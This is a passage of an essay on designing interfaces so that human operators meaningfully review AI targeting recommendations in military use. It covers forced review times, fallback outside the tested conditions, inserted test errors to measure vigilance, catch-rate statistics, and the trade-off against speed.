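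Even with equal buttons, operators may skip checking a recommendation if checking is hard work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats checking as something people do when the benefit seems worth the effort. An operator who can accept or reject in two seconds but needs 30 seconds to see the drone image has a reason to skip the image, unless it opens automatically as on Screen C.

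The wording of a question also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed five AI-written plans and drafts, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants answered questions about a plan's hidden assumptions, and others about what would happen if a step changed. Those asked about assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than those asked "what if", but neither group differed significantly from people who were asked nothing. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. A box with the question "What would have to be true for this to be a launcher?" may be worth trying, but a developer can't assume that any question is better than none.

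An interface could enforce a minimum review time by keeping the Accept button inactive for 60 seconds whenever civilians are nearby, while Reject works immediately. Operators might not use that time to review the recommendation, however. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which a forced delay failed to stop people from missing rare targets. The delay would probably help more if operators had a task to do during it, such as comparing the current image of a targeted vehicle with yesterday's image of the same spot.

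The minimum review time should also be long enough for a proper review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software security, proposes that an action should wait for human review only if the reviewer has more time than a competent person needs. Otherwise, it proposes that people set limits in advance and let the machine act within them. If a commander needs two minutes to study the image properly and the launcher leaves in 90 seconds, the commander can approve the recommendation but doesn't have time to check it properly.

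### Less machine authority outside the tested range

Developers can record the conditions in which they tested the software, such as the season, the type of camera and the kinds of vehicle. If fog covers the valley and the tests included no fog, the example screen could stop recommending a target, list the detected objects without ranking them, and show the operator the reason. The change shouldn't depend on the model's confidence score, because that score can be high even when the model is processing something unfamiliar.

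The conditions that matter can be hard to guess. Before their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues compared their AI's advice with the treatment of 6,928 patients. They estimated that the advice was better overall than the clinicians' decisions. That advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems but held up fairly well for the most severely ill. Targeting software might likewise work well at night and fail near building sites, and developers would find out only by reporting test results separately for each condition.

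The switch also has to come early enough for the analyst to make the decision. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) want people and machines to be able to divide tasks differently as circumstances change, but warn that suddenly giving a person a decision with too little time or information creates a moral crumple zone. The example screen should therefore change when the fog arrives, not when 20 seconds remain on the timer. Analysts would also need regular practice without recommendations.

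### Testing whether approval is real

An organisation can directly measure how often operators catch wrong recommendations by inserting some it knows to be wrong. Airports have done something similar for years. Their X-ray machines add images of guns, knives and bombs to scans of real bags, record whether the screener notices, and immediately display a message that it was a test.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The results predicted how well screeners detected real prohibited items that people tried to smuggle past them. This is good evidence that inserted cases can measure real vigilance, even though screeners know about the tests and some of the images look artificial.

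On the example screen, a test might show a recorded image of a lorry carrying pipes, labelled "Rocket launcher, 87%". Pressing Accept during a test must not send anything to the battery. A software fault there could be deadly, so such tests are safest in exercises or on recorded footage. The tests should also include correct recommendations, because an operator who rejects everything will catch every error.

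Inserted errors need to resemble the ones the software makes. Becker and colleagues found that inserted targets also made people better at spotting rare ones, but mainly when the two looked alike. Practice at spotting mislabelled buses may therefore do little to help an operator notice a mislabelled lorry full of pipes. Mistakes in the Air Force trials were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, according to an officer quoted in Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*.

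A handful of tests gives only a rough estimate of the share of inserted errors an operator catches. If the operator catches a share *p* of *n* errors, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is about 14 percentage points for 7 out of 10 and about 5 points for 70 out of 100. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated with a method that also works for small samples.

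| Inserted errors | Caught | Measured catch rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 400 | 280 | 70% | 65% to 74% |

With ten tests, an operator who misses most errors is hard to tell from one who catches nearly all of them. Five tests are even less informative, since an operator who catches 70% of errors on average has about a one in six chance of catching all five.

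Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener gave a minimally reliable score if the tests were hard enough. They recommend a higher standard if the score affects someone's job. The airport inserted a threat into 2.9% of images. At that rate, an analyst who handles 60 recommendations a shift would need about 3,450 recommendations, or 57 shifts, to take 100 tests. A unit could pool its operators' results to judge a screen much sooner than it could judge any one operator.

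Inserted errors show what operators miss, but to find out whether the software helped, the organisation needs to compare decisions made with and without advice. A decide-first screen already records the analyst's answers before and after the advice. Suppose the advice changes an analyst's answer in 30 cases, 22 times from wrong to right and 8 times from right to wrong. The software helped on balance, and those eight cases are the ones to study. But if the analyst switches to the software's answer every time the two disagree, the final approval is a formality, however carefully the analyst judged the image beforehand.

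The organisation should also log every change to the layout, wording, cut-offs and model, record which operators saw which version, and repeat the tests after each change. It is not enough to ask operators whether the new screen is better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for checking the work of AI agents. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

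A second round of tests some weeks later would help too. In one of Zhang's experiments, 47 people made 50 decisions with an AI's help. They accepted more of its wrong advice as they went on, even when they spread the work over ten short sessions.

### The costs, and the case for speed

A 60-second minimum on each of 60 recommendations takes up an hour of a shift. Annoyed operators will also find ways around safeguards. They can paste the same reason into every box, or answer "can't tell" each time to reveal the recommendation. The records would then show careful reviews that never happened, which could be worse than no records.

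The most serious drawback of these interfaces may be that operators reject good advice, which does more harm as the software improves. In September 2025 the Air Force held the third round of its DASH trials, in which military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with AI planning tools in a simulated battle. As Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training doesn't usually cover such a complex scenario. Even so, staff who often replaced the best tool's plans with their own would probably do harm.

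Offering people options can also fail when software generates them too quickly. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes an earlier round in which two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. That is far too many for a commander to compare, so something has to filter them before the commander sees any.

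A 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight and also get the full benefit of AI targeting. It points out that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. However, that rate is for the whole campaign, and several teams can work in parallel.

The article calls for governments to agree on which judgments must stay human, and suggests using a second AI to challenge the first one's recommendations. It also separates whether a strike would be lawful from whether it would be wise. In its example, the target is a commander involved in secret ceasefire talks, and calculating the blast radius can't settle whether to kill him.

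The best reply to the case for speed is that only some judgments need slowing. Software can work out which battery is in range at full speed, because the answer is easy to check. Operators should have more time to judge whether a vehicle is a launcher and whether to strike it with a market nearby. If planning falls from 19 minutes to one, a unit could add three minutes of review and still finish 15 minutes sooner. Reviewing 1,000 targets for three extra minutes each would take 50 hours of staff time, but reviewing only a tenth of them would take five hours. Simple rules could select that tenth without relying on the model's confidence, for example by flagging targets with civilians nearby or images more than a day old.

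The saving disappears if commanders use it to attack more targets instead. Some threats also leave no time for review. For those, van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making moral decisions in advance as far as possible, when there is more time to think but less information, and keeping the ability to adjust them at the last minute. For example, a commander could decide in the morning that nobody fires near the market between eleven and three. A missile-defence crew would have to make almost all of its moral decisions beforehand.

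### Whether these designs steer too

A defender of the green Accept button can fairly object that all these designs steer operators too, but toward caution. Ganapini and colleagues count showing advice after an initial decision as a nudge, and an inactive Accept button clearly favours not firing. The designs therefore need satisfactory answers to the same four questions as any other feature.

Cognitive forcing does fairly well on the test of whether an interface's effect tracks the AI's reliability. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, it raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. A fixed delay is harder to defend because it holds up good and bad recommendations equally, so it needs evidence that operators use the time to tell them apart. Showing contrary evidence passes the test only if the evidence is real. Software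 that printed three doubts beside every target, even a launcher filmed while firing, would steer operators toward rejecting recommendations regardless of their reliability, just as a green button steers them toward approval.

Operators can easily notice all of these features, and a trainer could explain them without weakening their effect. Most also take little effort to resist, since recording a first answer takes a few seconds. But operators can't get around a minimum review time, so it is more a rule than a nudge. It should come from a commander's written order and include an emergency override that records who used it.

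An interface feature can serve different aims depending on how the organisation uses it. A field where analysts record their reasons can help them think and help engineers find faults. But a ministry could also leave these signed statements unread until a strike goes wrong, then use the relevant one against the analyst who wrote it.

Requiring equal effort to accept or reject a recommendation is the easiest design to defend, because it mostly removes a push toward accepting that someone else added. To judge the other designs, an army would have to count launchers that escape as carefully as it counts lorries hit by mistake.
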